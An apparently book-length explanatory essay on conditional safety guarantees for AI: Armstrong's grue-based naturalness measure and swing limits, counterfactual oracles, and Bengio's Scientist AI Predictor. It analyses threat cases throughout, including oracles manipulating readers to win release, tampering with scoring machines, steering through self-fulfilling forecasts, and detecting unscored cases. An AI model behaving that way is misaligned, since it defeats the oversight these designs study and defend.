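To rule out a fact like W ("nuclear war if the president died, and peace if the president lived"), designers would need a test that separates it from ordinary facts such as "nuclear war". Armstrong and Levinstein thought this would be difficult, because nobody has an easy way to tell natural concepts from artificial ones. Armstrong's attempt at a test starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman devised in the late 1940s.

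### Green, blue, grue and bleen

Goodman asked why finding a green emerald supports the claim that all emeralds are green. He invented the word "grue", which *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains as "green before time t or blue after time t". Every green emerald found before t is also grue. So the same emeralds fit the claim that all emeralds are grue, which predicts that emeralds found after t will be blue. Nobody expects that, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with the prediction.

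Armstrong replaced the date with a condition, C, and paired grue with a second invented colour, bleen:

| | C is true | C is false |
|---|---|---|
| A grue object is | Green | Blue |
| A bleen object is | Blue | Green |

W has the same structure, with war and peace in place of green and blue.

Whether a word's definition is disjunctive, meaning that it joins two unrelated halves, depends on which words you start with. People often dismiss grue because its definition is disjunctive, but someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" could dismiss green for the same reason, since they would have to define it as "grue if C is true, and bleen if C is false". *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of lecture notes, makes the same point about Goodman's original colours.

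Banning every concept that depends on time would exclude some useful ones. For example, cosmologists can use the concept of happening within 30 milliseconds of the big bang in good hypotheses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* notes. Choosing the simplest concept doesn't show which concepts are natural either, because simplicity depends on the language, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains. Green is simpler than grue in English, but the reverse is true in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen".

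Some messy definitions are also extremely useful. Armstrong's example is energy, which an imagined philosopher defines as the sum of terms for an object's height, speed squared, temperature and composition.

Goodman concluded that people favour green only because the word is entrenched in how they classify things. The philosopher W. V. Quine hoped that evolution had given people categories that suit the world. Neither answer offers much reassurance to someone building an AI, since the AI may form its own concepts without human habits or ancestors.

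Armstrong answers that whether a category is natural depends on the evidence available in a particular world. On Earth, someone in a lit basement can see that an emerald is green without knowing the time, and can read a clock without learning anything about emeralds. But they would almost never find out that an object is currently grue without also learning its colour and whether C is true.

The evidence could be different on other worlds. Armstrong describes a planet, Chiron Beta Prime, with several green suns that are always visible and a large blue sun that rises and sets. Let C be the condition that the blue sun is down. Diamonds there are grue, because they look green when C is true and blue when it is false. The inhabitants can identify a diamond by its hardness, without knowing how it looks or whether the blue sun is up. Grue is a sensible category for them, and it covers a group of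 colours that includes what people on Earth call white. On a second planet, with one large green sun and several small blue ones, bleen is the sensible category.

### Measuring how natural a fact is

Armstrong turned this idea into a number. Let Z be a yes-or-no fact, such as "the object is green", and let e be a piece of evidence the AI might find. In the notation of *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, with C for the condition, the measure is the variance over the expected evidence of

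L(e) = log[P(C∧Z|e) P(¬C∧¬Z|e) / (P(C∧¬Z|e) P(¬C∧Z|e))]

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and P(C∧Z|e) is the probability, after the AI has seen e, that C and Z are both true.

The fraction equals the odds on Z if C is true, P(C∧Z|e)/P(C∧¬Z|e), divided by the odds on Z if C is false, P(¬C∧Z|e)/P(¬C∧¬Z|e). L(e) is the logarithm of this fraction. If every piece of evidence changes both odds by the same factor, L(e) never changes and its variance is zero. Z is then a natural category relative to C and the expected evidence.

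Suppose C has probability 0.5 and is independent of an object's colour, which is either green or blue. The AI expects one of two equally likely observations. One raises the probability of green to 0.9, and the other lowers it to 0.1. Neither changes the probability of C.

| Fact | P(green) after the observation | Odds if C is true | Odds if C is false | L(e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
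| Green | 0.1 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Grue | 0.9 | 9 | 1/9 | +4.39 |
| Grue | 0.1 | 1/9 | 9 | −4.39 |

For grue, evidence of greenness raises the odds if C is true and lowers them if C is false. The fraction is 81 after one observation and 1/81 after the other, so its natural logarithm, L(e), is about 4.39 or −4.39. These values average zero, so the variance of L(e) is 4.39², or about 19.3. For green, the variance is 0.

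W would also score 19.3, and "nuclear war" would score 0, if the AI expected equally strong evidence about whether there was a war that didn't depend on the president's health, such as satellite photographs. No restriction in Armstrong's six failed attempts at the president problem distinguished between those two facts.

The measure is also unaffected by evidence about C alone. Such evidence multiplies P(C∧Z|e) and P(C∧¬Z|e) by the same factor, which cancels because one is in the numerator and the other in the denominator. Designers can therefore use the measure even if they are almost certain that C is false, provided none of the four probabilities is zero. Swapping C and ¬C turns L(e) into −L(e) and leaves the variance unchanged, so the same test works for extending good behaviour in either direction.

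For a fact with more than two possible values, such as whether an object is red, green or blue, Armstrong proposed calculating a variance for each pair of values and taking the largest.

### The choice of evidence

The result depends heavily on what evidence the designers expect. Suppose the AI will see only clocks, so its observations move the probability of C to 0.9 or 0.1 and leave the probability of green at 0.5. All four odds in the table then stay at 1, L(e) is always 0, and grue gets a perfect score. If green were already 90% likely, L(e) for grue would be 4.39 after every observation, so its variance would still be zero.

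The inhabitants of Chiron Beta Prime would get the opposite result from ours. If a hardness test moves the probability of grue to 0.9 or 0.1 without giving any information about C, then grue scores 0 and green scores 19.3. Armstrong wanted this, since the measure should reflect the world the AI is in. But designers who choose an unrepresentative sample of evidence can therefore get a perfect score for a dangerous concept.

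A powerful AI could also change the evidence. Armstrong warns that it might hide everything in boxes, smash the clocks and fill the universe with devices that detect whether an object is currently bleen. Bleen would then count as a natural category, because people could easily tell whether an object was bleen but would struggle to learn its colour or the time. He proposes defining the evidence as a theoretical sample that the AI can't physically affect. In the laser design, for example, the sample is a random selection of what exists in space at the moment both AIs start, so smashing clocks afterwards doesn't change the score.

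Even a good sample will contain some awkward evidence. Armstrong gives the example of somebody who writes that either the object is green and the sun hasn't set, or both statements are false. An AI that gives this any credence has learned something about the connection between colour and time, and green no longer scores exactly zero. Suppose one observation in 1,000 is a riddle of this kind. Half the riddles say that the object is green exactly when C is true, half say that it is blue exactly when C is true, and the AI believes each with 90% confidence. L(e) is then +4.39 or −4.39 for the riddles and 0 for everything else, so green has a variance of

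0.001 × 19.3 ≈ 0.019

Designers would therefore have to accept facts with low variance as well as those with none. Armstrong saw no principled way to decide how low the variance should be.

### Natural facts that mix in unnatural ones

A test that tolerates low scores can be cheated. For example, a fact could be green 99% of the time and grue the other 1%, as chosen by a hidden random device. With the two colour observations from the table, this mixture has a variance of only about 0.007. If one observation in 1,000 is a riddle, the mixture scores about 0.026 and pure green scores 0.019. A designer who knew both scores could set the threshold between them, but would already know which fact was the mixture.

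Armstrong therefore added a ban on decomposition. A fact Z fails the test if some other fact Y has a lower variance and agrees with Z either whenever C is true or whenever C is false. The mixture and grue itself both fail because they agree with green whenever C is true, and green has a lower variance.

Checking this ban thoroughly would be very difficult. Suppose a situation consists of five yes-or-no facts besides C. There are then 32 possible situations in which C is false. A rival fact that agrees with Z when C is true can be either true or false in each of them, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, rivals to consider. Designers would need a proof or a much shorter list. Armstrong was also clear about the idea he wanted to capture, that Z shouldn't be a combination of more natural parts, but "somewhat unsure" that the definition captured it.

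### Limiting the swing between the two cases

A natural fact can still be closely tied to C. Suppose the vice president is 99.9% likely to be in office on 2 April if the president dies the day before, and 0.001% likely otherwise. A photograph of the vice president at the president's desk might multiply the odds that the vice president is in office by 20 whether or not the president died, which leaves L(e) unchanged. The fact gets a perfect score, but an AI calibrated only for worlds where the president dies would have seen almost no cases in which the vice president is not in office.

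*Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* adds a limit on how far the probabilities may swing. Let a be any combination of values of the facts the AI uses. The limit is

1/100 ≤ P(a given C) / P(a given not C) ≤ 100

The vice president's taking office swings by a factor of about 100,000, so the AI couldn't use it.

The limit gives designers something they can calculate. Suppose the AI fails in some combinations of these facts and not in others, and whether it fails depends on nothing else. Every bad combination is at most 100 times as likely outside C as under it. Adding them up gives

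P(failure given not C) ≤ 100 × P(failure given C)

An AI that fails once in 10,000 times under C can therefore fail at most once in 100 times outside C, whereas the original guarantee allowed it to fail every time there.

In the earlier example, a system fails 0.1% of the time under C, and C holds 95% of the time. The guarantee alone allows harm in up to 5.1% of cases. The swing limit caps the failure rate outside C at 100 times the rate under C, which is 10% here, so the total is at most about 0.6%. If C holds only 1% of the time, as for Alice, the limit lowers the bound from about 99% to 9.9%. But the limit adds nothing if the system fails 1% of the time or more under C, because 100 times that is at least 100%.

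The calculation needs both of Armstrong's requirements. If the AI's behaviour depended on W, the same combination of ordinary facts could be safe when C was true and disastrous when it was false, and the sum over bad combinations would no longer work. Naturalness is supposed to prevent that dependence. The swing limit then controls how often the bad combinations occur.

Designers also have to apply the limit to combinations of facts instead of checking each fact separately. Suppose seven independent facts are each 20% likely under C and 40% likely outside it. Each fact's probability differs by only a factor of 2. The probability that all seven are true is about 1 in 78,000 under C and 1 in 610 outside it, which differs by a factor of 128, so the combination breaks the limit.

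A mixture of facts can also stay within a swing limit. Suppose the meaning of a fact Z depends on a die roll. On a six, Z is true if the president has a state funeral this month, and on any other roll it is true if a coin lands heads. If the funeral is practically certain after a death and practically impossible otherwise, Z is true about 58% of the time when the president dies and 42% of the time when the president lives. Z's swing is only 1.4, even though the funeral's swing is enormous. Armstrong therefore also bans any fact that designers can split into natural parts with larger swings.

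All this can leave the AI without facts it needs. In the president problem, the safe rule was to launch a coup if the vice president took office, and the swing limit excludes that fact. "Nuclear war" would also exceed the limit if war were 99.9% likely after the president's death and unlikely otherwise. The method therefore works better for conditions that change the world moderately than for ones that transform it.

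### Robots that can see each other

Armstrong intended these rules for a harder version of the asteroid design. Alice and Bob each write the goals of a robot that moves around, sees things and physically aims the laser, instead of just sending the laser coordinates. In this version, the asteroid isn't certain to hit Earth and the laser isn't perfectly effective, so a correct shot reduces the chance of impact by about a factor of 10.

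For Alice, C is again the condition that Bob is off. Alice's goal is for the laser to get the correct x-coordinate, and it has a strong incentive to keep its impact low if C is true. Alice has to write the robot's utility function using only facts that meet the requirements above, with naturalness measured on the fixed sample of evidence. Bob has the same instructions with the roles reversed.

Suppose the chance of seeing a second robot at work is one in a million if Bob is off and close to 1 if Bob is on. The chance changes by a factor of far more than 100, so Alice can't write a goal for its robot that refers to seeing the other one. "The asteroid hits Earth" might be 90% likely if Bob is off and 9% likely if both AIs are on. The chance of a hit then changes by a factor of 10 and the chance of a miss by a factor of about 9. Both are below 100, so Alice can write a goal that refers to the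 asteroid hitting Earth.

If the design works, Alice's robot sees Bob's robot and carries on, because nothing in its goals gives it a reason to change. It doesn't need to dismiss Bob's robot as a hallucination or a hoax. It also keeps its motive to avoid taking over the world, since that motive depends only on facts with limited swings.

The robot can still draw conclusions from what it sees. If Bob's robot is aiming correctly, a correct x-coordinate will probably save the planet. One reader argued that this inference would stop the robot from aiming. Alice can treat the coordinate as harmless by supposing that Bob is off, but a robot whose goals can't depend on C has to allow for the case where Bob is on. Armstrong acknowledged this tension between aiming and low impact.

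Armstrong and Levinstein had anticipated this difficulty. They didn't want the robot to extend low impact so far that it included withholding the coordinate. They suggested either using categories that are roughly independent of C or leaving a clearly successful deflection out of the impact calculation.

Armstrong expected the design to fail in one of three ways. The dangerous failure happens if the ban on decomposition doesn't work. An artificial concept could then get into the robot's goals, and its behaviour when Bob is on would become undefined. Armstrong again expected this to mean only that there would be no optimisation pressure, which may be too hopeful. If W itself got into the goals, the robot would gain points by starting a war.

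The other failures are harmless by comparison. Alice might find no way to build a low-impact robot from the permitted facts and so do nothing. Or it might get around the designers' attempts to increase its impact and remain an ordinary low-impact AI that achieves little. Armstrong called this outcome "not ideal, but not deadly", which is true of the AI's own actions, although the asteroid would probably still hit.

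### A hundredfold increase in the risk of war

A reader of the proposal asked whether Alice's robot could build another agent that would do something drastic only if Bob was on. Armstrong answered that the rules were designed to prevent goals containing "only if Bob is on". The reader then suggested a goal that didn't mention Bob, which was to create an agent with a particular source code, S. Whether that agent exists doesn't depend on C, and "an agent with code S exists" doesn't seem to split into simpler facts.

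Armstrong replied that it does split in the relevant sense. Suppose S is the code of a superintelligent AI that starts a nuclear war only if Bob is on. If Bob was on, a later nuclear war is evidence that the robot created the agent, but if Bob was off, it is not. The evidence changes the odds by different factors in the two cases, as it does for grue.

The reader pointed out that the same argument would rule out the robot's job. Seeing a laser destroy the asteroid is evidence of a correct x-coordinate only if Bob was on to supply the y-coordinate. Armstrong conceded this and said that the AI couldn't use "the laser destroys the asteroid" but could use "the asteroid hits Earth", which changes by only a factor of 10. Whether the robot could have a goal about S would then depend on how much S changed the probability of nuclear war.

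This made the limit of 100 look far too generous. One comment in the discussion reads, "A probability increase of 100 is not safe for things like nuclear war!" If the risk of war this year is 0.1% with Bob off, the limit allows it to reach 10% with Bob on. The earlier calculation only bounds the probability of failure at 100 times its value under C, and that bound is unacceptable for the worst outcomes.

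Another idea in the discussion was to use a series of AIs that would each slightly raise the probability of the desired event, but nobody explained how to stop them from also raising the probabilities of other events. For example, if seven AIs each doubled the risk of war, together they would multiply it by 128.

Armstrong proposed reducing the limit to 2 and making an exception for the asteroid. A week later, someone would announce whether it had missed Earth. Let A be the announcement that it missed. The limit would then apply to

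P(a given C and A) / P(a given not C and A)

This compares worlds where Bob was off and the asteroid missed by luck to worlds where Bob was on and it missed. The two AIs may change the asteroid's chance of missing by any amount, but a world they have saved must otherwise look much like a lucky one. In the example above, if the risk of war was 0.1% in the lucky worlds, it could rise only to 0.2%.

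The exception works because people can say exactly what effect they want and can recognise it when it happens. A robot with a broader job, such as running a hospital, would have many intended effects with swings above 2, and its designers would have to specify each one. The original idea was appealing partly because designers wouldn't need to list what the AI should and shouldn't change.

Armstrong wrote that he wasn't sure the proposal as a whole was sound, asked for criticism, and later added that the explanation was unclear and would need redoing.

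### Later work on natural concepts

Armstrong's measure seems to have had little direct follow-up, and no published experiment appears to have applied it to a trained model. Armstrong moved on to concept extrapolation, which looks for several possible extensions of a concept instead of trying to identify the natural one in advance. Researchers have continued to study what makes a concept natural, and some of their answers bear on whether his approach was reasonable.

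*The New Riddle of Induction*, a post on LessWrong, cites the measure but looks for the solution in the reasoner's perspective. It argues that a "neutral perspective" on colour exists, and that an agent can't be certain its own perspective is neutral but can consider this much more probable than the alternatives. The designers of an AI safety guarantee would then have to rely on the AI's estimate of how likely its own perspective is to be neutral.

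The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) reached a view closer to Armstrong's. He distinguishes properties that are natural in themselves from those that are natural for us. Greenness is messy in terms of fundamental physics, so it may be far too unnatural for induction if its complexity is measured in those terms. Pruss suggests measuring complexity relative to properties that people can directly observe, which makes green much simpler than grue.

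On Pruss's account, a machine with different senses could have different natural concepts. One of Armstrong's readers gave the example of an agent with an internal lamp that occasionally changes colour. For that agent, grue and bleen could be the simplest concepts, even on Earth. Designers who calculated Armstrong's measure from the evidence people see, rather than from what the AI's sensors record, might approve concepts that the AI doesn't have.

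Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, argues that a real solution has to identify which scientific models deserve our confidence in general, not just deal with grue. Armstrong's measure doesn't attempt that, because it tests whether a fact is natural relative to one known condition. A concept could flip between green and blue with some other event, D, and still get a perfect score if D was independent of both C and the evidence.

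This narrower aim is defensible for a conditional guarantee. If D is equally common whether or not C holds, designers can discover the resulting failures by testing under C. The dangerous concepts flip rarely under C and often outside it, and the measure detects them. Suppose a concept swaps green and blue 0.1% of the time when C is true and 50% of the time when it is false. With the two colour observations used earlier, its variance is about 4.8. However, designers have to know what C is, and real systems often depend on conditions that nobody has written down.

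Other alignment researchers also centre their work on natural concepts. *The Plan* (2025) proposes understanding abstraction well enough to find a good goal among an AI's internal concepts and then direct the AI towards it. The researchers behind this strategy concentrate on natural abstraction because they see it as the obstacle that blocks most otherwise promising plans.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a formal test for such concepts that, like Armstrong's, depends on the structure of the evidence. The first requirement, mediation, is that the concept accounts for everything that different parts of the data have in common. The second, redundancy, is that each part contains the same information about the concept. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, widely separated regions have nothing in common except their temperature, and you can find the temperature from any one of them. Concepts that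 meet both requirements are guaranteed to translate between agents that divide the world into concepts differently.

Several photographs of one gemstone, with no information about the time, each show its colour. Once you know the colour, the remaining differences in angle and lighting are unrelated from one photograph to the next. Green versus blue therefore meets both requirements. Grue fails mediation, because if you know only that the stone is currently grue, one photograph still helps you predict the colour in the next.

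The result is less clear if every photograph also carries the same time stamp, which shows whether C is true. The photographs then share both the colour and the time, so the concept that passes is the pair "colour and C". But the pair "grue and C" contains the same information, because anyone who knows whether a stone is grue and whether C is true can work out its colour. Both pairs therefore pass, and the designers would still have to choose green over grue themselves.

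## Can the AI be kept from telling the two cases apart?

Armstrong's test for natural categories restricts the facts that an AI's goals may depend on. Designers could instead restrict what the AI knows when it acts. If the AI has to act before a random event decides whether C holds, and it has the same information either way, it will do the same thing in both cases. If it chooses partly at random, the probabilities will be the same:

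P(action given C) = P(action given not C)

The AI's behaviour in the uncovered case is then defined, because it is the same as in the covered case, where designers can study it. The guarantee still doesn't cover the effects of that behaviour, which can differ between the two cases, as the effects of Alice's x-coordinate do.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, although its answers can still influence the people who read them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give that answer. Designers could remove the motive by always shutting down the oracle, without any reward,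 before anyone read its answer, but then it would also have no reason to answer correctly.

Their solution is the counterfactual oracle. Let C be the event that a random device erases the answer before anyone can read it. The design works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question with a measurable answer, such as a share price in three months' time.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether the device will erase its answer.
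3. If the device erases the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the result and scores the oracle.
4. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. People read the answer only after that.

Let F be the true value and o the oracle's answer. One suitable score is −(F − o)², which penalises large errors heavily. The oracle's expected reward is then

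−P(C) × [Var(F given C) + (o − E[F given C])²]

The first term in the brackets is the variance of F, which the oracle can't change because nobody reads o when C is true. The oracle does best by making the second term zero, so it answers E[F given C], the average value it expects if nobody reads the answer. A message that persuades people to release the oracle earns no points if they read it, and probably loses points as a poor forecast if the device erases it.

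As in the noisy-gas design, the AI must be unable to influence the random device. Otherwise the oracle would try to prevent erasure, because this score is never above zero.

### When the forecast changes the price

Suppose a price will be 100 if nobody reads the forecast and 80 if people read it and react. The device erases 1% of answers, and only erased answers are scored. An erased answer of 100 scores 0 and an erased answer of 80 scores −400, so answering 80 lowers the oracle's average score by 4 points. The oracle therefore answers 100, which is correct if the answer is erased but 20 too high if people read it.

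Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the same effect in an experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. These profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody read the forecast. If people did read it, a company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, but not on forecasts people read. Once the network predicts the unread profits perfectly, every profitable company makes 30% more than the forecast people read.

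Publishing 7.8 instead wouldn't fix the error, because the company would then make about 8.9. The only forecast that comes true once people read it is 10.5:

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5

Scoring the oracle on answers that people read would encourage it to find such forecasts, but it could also let the oracle choose among outcomes. Suppose someone asks it to name the most profitable company and predict that company's profit. A company that would have made 15 will make 26.25 if the oracle predicts 26.25, which is more than the 25 that the most profitable company would make without a forecast. By the same formula, the oracle could name any of 11 companies and be exactly right, a choice the counterfactual oracle doesn't have.

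Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer about the unread case describes a situation that won't occur, because anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer. This is a serious problem for an investor. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that it matters less to someone who wants a warning, because people who ask about future risks want to use the answer to prevent them. For example, a prediction that a dam will fail if nobody reads the answer is useful even though the engineers who read it will repair the dam.

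Heitzig would let the oracle take its readers into account but have it report a set of probabilities built by a fixed rule. The set starts with the probability that would result if the oracle gave no answer. The oracle then adds the probability that would result from announcing each part of the set so far, and repeats this step until the set stops growing.

For example, a start-up might have a 30% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. Announcing 30% attracts a few investors and raises the chance to 40%. Announcing 40%, or both figures together, also leads to 40%. The set then stops growing, so the oracle must report "30% or 40%" and has no choice in the answer. This set excludes 90% even if announcing 90% would also make it come true, though Heitzig offers a variant that includes such answers. In either version, the oracle must predict how people would react to many possible announcements,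 and Heitzig notes that it is hard to design scores that reward honest sets.

### What random scoring proves, and what it costs

The counterfactual oracle is a form of supervised learning, which trains a system on questions with known answers. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that erasing an answer means choosing its question for training. The system that records the correct answer must be isolated from the oracle's output. Training continues while the oracle is in use so that it can adjust as the world changes, although it may perform badly while adjusting.

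The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described the same idea in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The choice of which answers to score comes after the system has answered. If the system can't predict that choice, it can't tell the questions it trains on from the ones it answers for users. Christiano concluded that a system that behaves well on the training questions must also behave well on users' questions.

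Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen answers contain no serious errors. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of such a clean record would be only about 5%:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Designers can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 0.3% for both scored and unscored answers. At that rate, 99,000 unscored answers could still include almost 300 serious errors.

This result concerns only errors that the scoring system can detect. Two equally accurate forecasts would get the same score even if the wording of one might cause panic, so the score doesn't favour the harmless wording. Restricting the oracle's answer to a single number reduces this risk. Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a separate "low-bandwidth" oracle. People always read its answers, but it can only choose from a list of answers that the designers consider safe.

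If the device erases answers more often, random scoring takes less time but users lose more answers. At a rate of 1%, getting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. If users ask 100 questions a day, that takes 1,000 days, and if the answers are forecasts about the following three months, the last scores arrive three months later. At 10%, it would take only about 10,000 questions, but users would lose a tenth of the answers.

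Scoring an answer may also require real work. If the oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will succeed, someone has to test the treatment even when the device has erased the answer, because otherwise the oracle gets no useful feedback.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests a version in which the erasures happen only in the AI's model of the world, so users never lose a real answer. But the designers then have no real erased cases to compare with the model's predictions.

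### How the separation can fail

Some trained models can recognise when they are being tested. If an oracle could similarly tell which answers the device would erase, it could answer those well and do anything on the rest. But the design can also fail when the oracle can't tell which answers will be erased.

Alex Turner, a researcher who commented on the supervised-learning post, objected that the oracle might influence the scoring system, which is a physical machine. Suppose training could produce either a model that tries to make its answers accurate or one that tries to lower the error the machine records. The two behave identically until the second finds a way to tamper with the machine, so the designers can't tell from good scores which one they have. Even the first might try to change the true value to match its answer. To be safe, a model would have to minimise its error while acting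 as if it had no influence on the true value. One participant called such a model "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

An oracle might also care about its scores on later questions. Suppose it changes a forecast by 2 points. If the device erases the forecast, the oracle loses 4 points, which at a 1% erasure rate is an expected loss of 0.04. If people read the forecast, the change calms the market and reduces the squared error on each of the next 100 forecasts by 1 point. About one of those will be erased and scored, so the expected gain is 0.99 × 100 × 0.01, or 0.99 points. The oracle would therefore change the forecast if it counted future scores, but not if it counted only its current score.

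Participants disagreed about how likely training is to produce models whose aims are limited to a single episode, meaning one question and its score. One said that most algorithms in use were known to converge, at least roughly, on doing well within each episode. Another thought that models with longer-term aims might still appear, because they could be simpler or easier for training to find.

Other oracles can cause the same trouble. Suppose that whenever the device erases an answer, people put the same question to a second oracle, whose device also erases 1% of its answers. In the price example, the first oracle would now expect a price of

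0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 100 = 80.2

This suits readers better, but the first oracle's score now depends on the second oracle's published forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should repeat a question after an erasure.

That rule is hard to enforce if rival firms each build an oracle. If ten firms use independent devices that each erase 1% of answers, the chance that the other nine erase theirs when the first does is 10⁻¹⁸. Nearly every scored forecast would concern a market that other oracles had influenced. A commenter feared that the oracles would learn manipulative forecasts from each other unless the firms used the same random numbers.

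If the oracle behaves the same way in both cases, a fault in the erased case can also affect the answers people read. If the oracle predicts that a hostile government or AI will take over its scoring system, its best answer is whatever that agent will reward. Since the oracle can't tell the two cases apart, it gives that answer to its readers too.

### Hiding the condition from an observer

Alice could act with no information about whether Bob is on and still build a robot that finds out later. To prevent this, Armstrong suggested adding his test for implicit mentions of the condition to Alice's objective, alongside the task score and the impact penalty. In the test, a superintelligent observer sees everything Alice outputs and knows that she is acting as if some event were true, but not which event. The output fails if the observer can work out that the event is "Bob is off".

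Suppose the observer starts with 1,000 equally likely events, and Alice outputs plans for the treacherous robot, which includes a detector for Bob. The observer estimates that an AI acting as if Bob were off would produce such plans one time in 10, and an AI with any other condition would do so one time in 100,000. The probability that Alice's event is "Bob is off" then rises from 0.1% to about 91%:

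(0.001 × 0.1) / (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.91

Plans for the careful robot might be equally likely whatever the event was, which would leave the probability at 0.1%. If a robot is safe when Bob is off, and nothing in its program depends on whether Bob is off, it will probably behave the same way when he is on.

To use this filter, designers would need to specify the observer's initial beliefs and decide how much it may learn from Alice's output. They would also need a way to calculate its conclusions without a superintelligence. A weaker substitute might miss a detector that was hidden in a long program or that relied on a proxy for whether Bob is on.

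The filter could also reject the output the designers want. If Alice sends only an x-coordinate to a laser that needs two coordinates, the observer may suspect that Alice's condition concerns whoever supplies the other one. The guard robot that removes anything moving near the laser could pass the filter because its plans reveal nothing about Bob, even though it would attack him if he were on.

### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

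More recently, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have been developing "Scientist AI", an approach that tries to train an AI with no preference about the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true given a fixed set of data.

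The Predictor's training data separate facts from claims. For example, it trains on the fact that a particular person said "Red is the best colour", rather than on the claim itself. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will lead the Predictor to explain people's goals without adopting them.

They also require "consequence-invariant" training, which means nothing in the training process may reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Developers couldn't even choose between two versions by checking whose published forecasts came true, because this could favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

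The Predictor can still predict the effects of its own answers. In the price example, it could predict a price of 100 if the system publishes nothing and 80 if the system publishes a forecast of 100. It models publishing that forecast as an outside intervention, written do(answer = 100). Unlike the counterfactual oracle, it can predict what happens when people read its answer, and nobody has to erase any answers.

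A separate program, called the scaffold, decides what to publish by searching for a forecast that will still be correct after publication. If several qualify, it chooses using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none does, it can choose the one that comes closest. Heitzig suggests set-valued answers to remove this choice.

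Bengio and colleagues use an example to show why accuracy alone doesn't prevent steering. A counter moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, anywhere between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore push the counter towards +10, without ever making a false forecast, by forecasting 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

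The formal definition of consequence-invariance rules this out by requiring symmetry. If the Predictor pushes the counter to the right at +5, it has to push equally hard to the left at −5, so it can't steer towards +10 from both places. It could still steer towards 0, because that is symmetrical. A trained Predictor might also break the symmetry by mistake, since the requirement applies to the training process rather than to every Predictor it produces.

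### What the Predictor's guarantee assumes

For the Predictor, C is a set of assumptions about data, training and deployment, rather than an event such as erasure. The system also has a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the chance of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 0.3% with it, the log-odds rise by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

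A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, its answers would together raise the log-odds of the harm by more than the designers allow. The main theorem sets a limit on the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ g × r

Bengio and colleagues group untrained Predictors by how far their predictions are from the ideal ones, and define r as the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. Training can multiply that share by at most g. If r is one in a billion and g is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If g is also a billion, the limit is 100%, so the theorem doesn't help.

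Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate g or r directly in practice. They expect g to be small because training doesn't reward harmful effects. They argue that r is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the chatbot can cause severe harm only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

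The tiny figure depends on the errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't require. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of Predictors had that belief, r would be at least 1% for this harm. Experiments could show that r is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that r is small.

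The argument also depends on the assumptions that nobody has chosen the data to steer the Predictor, that withholding an answer is the safe option, and that an ideal Predictor with the guardrail would be safe for as long as it is used. Checking each answer separately doesn't establish the last assumption. If the guardrail's threshold is 0.01 and each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by just under that, the total increase is nearly 10. This multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%.

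Much of the system also hasn't been built yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation must achieve but don't provide a complete algorithm for it, and they haven't shown that current training methods meet their requirements. An earlier proposal for Scientist AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), notes that researchers had tried the relevant inference methods only on short theories in particular fields, with neural networks much smaller than those of leading AIs.

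The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that use the Predictor. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and another part of the system compares them with safety limits before allowing the installation. The agent that wrote the patch may have a stake in the result even if the Predictor has none, so the designers need separate evidence that the whole system is safe.

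## Can a system notice that the condition has failed and switch to something safe?

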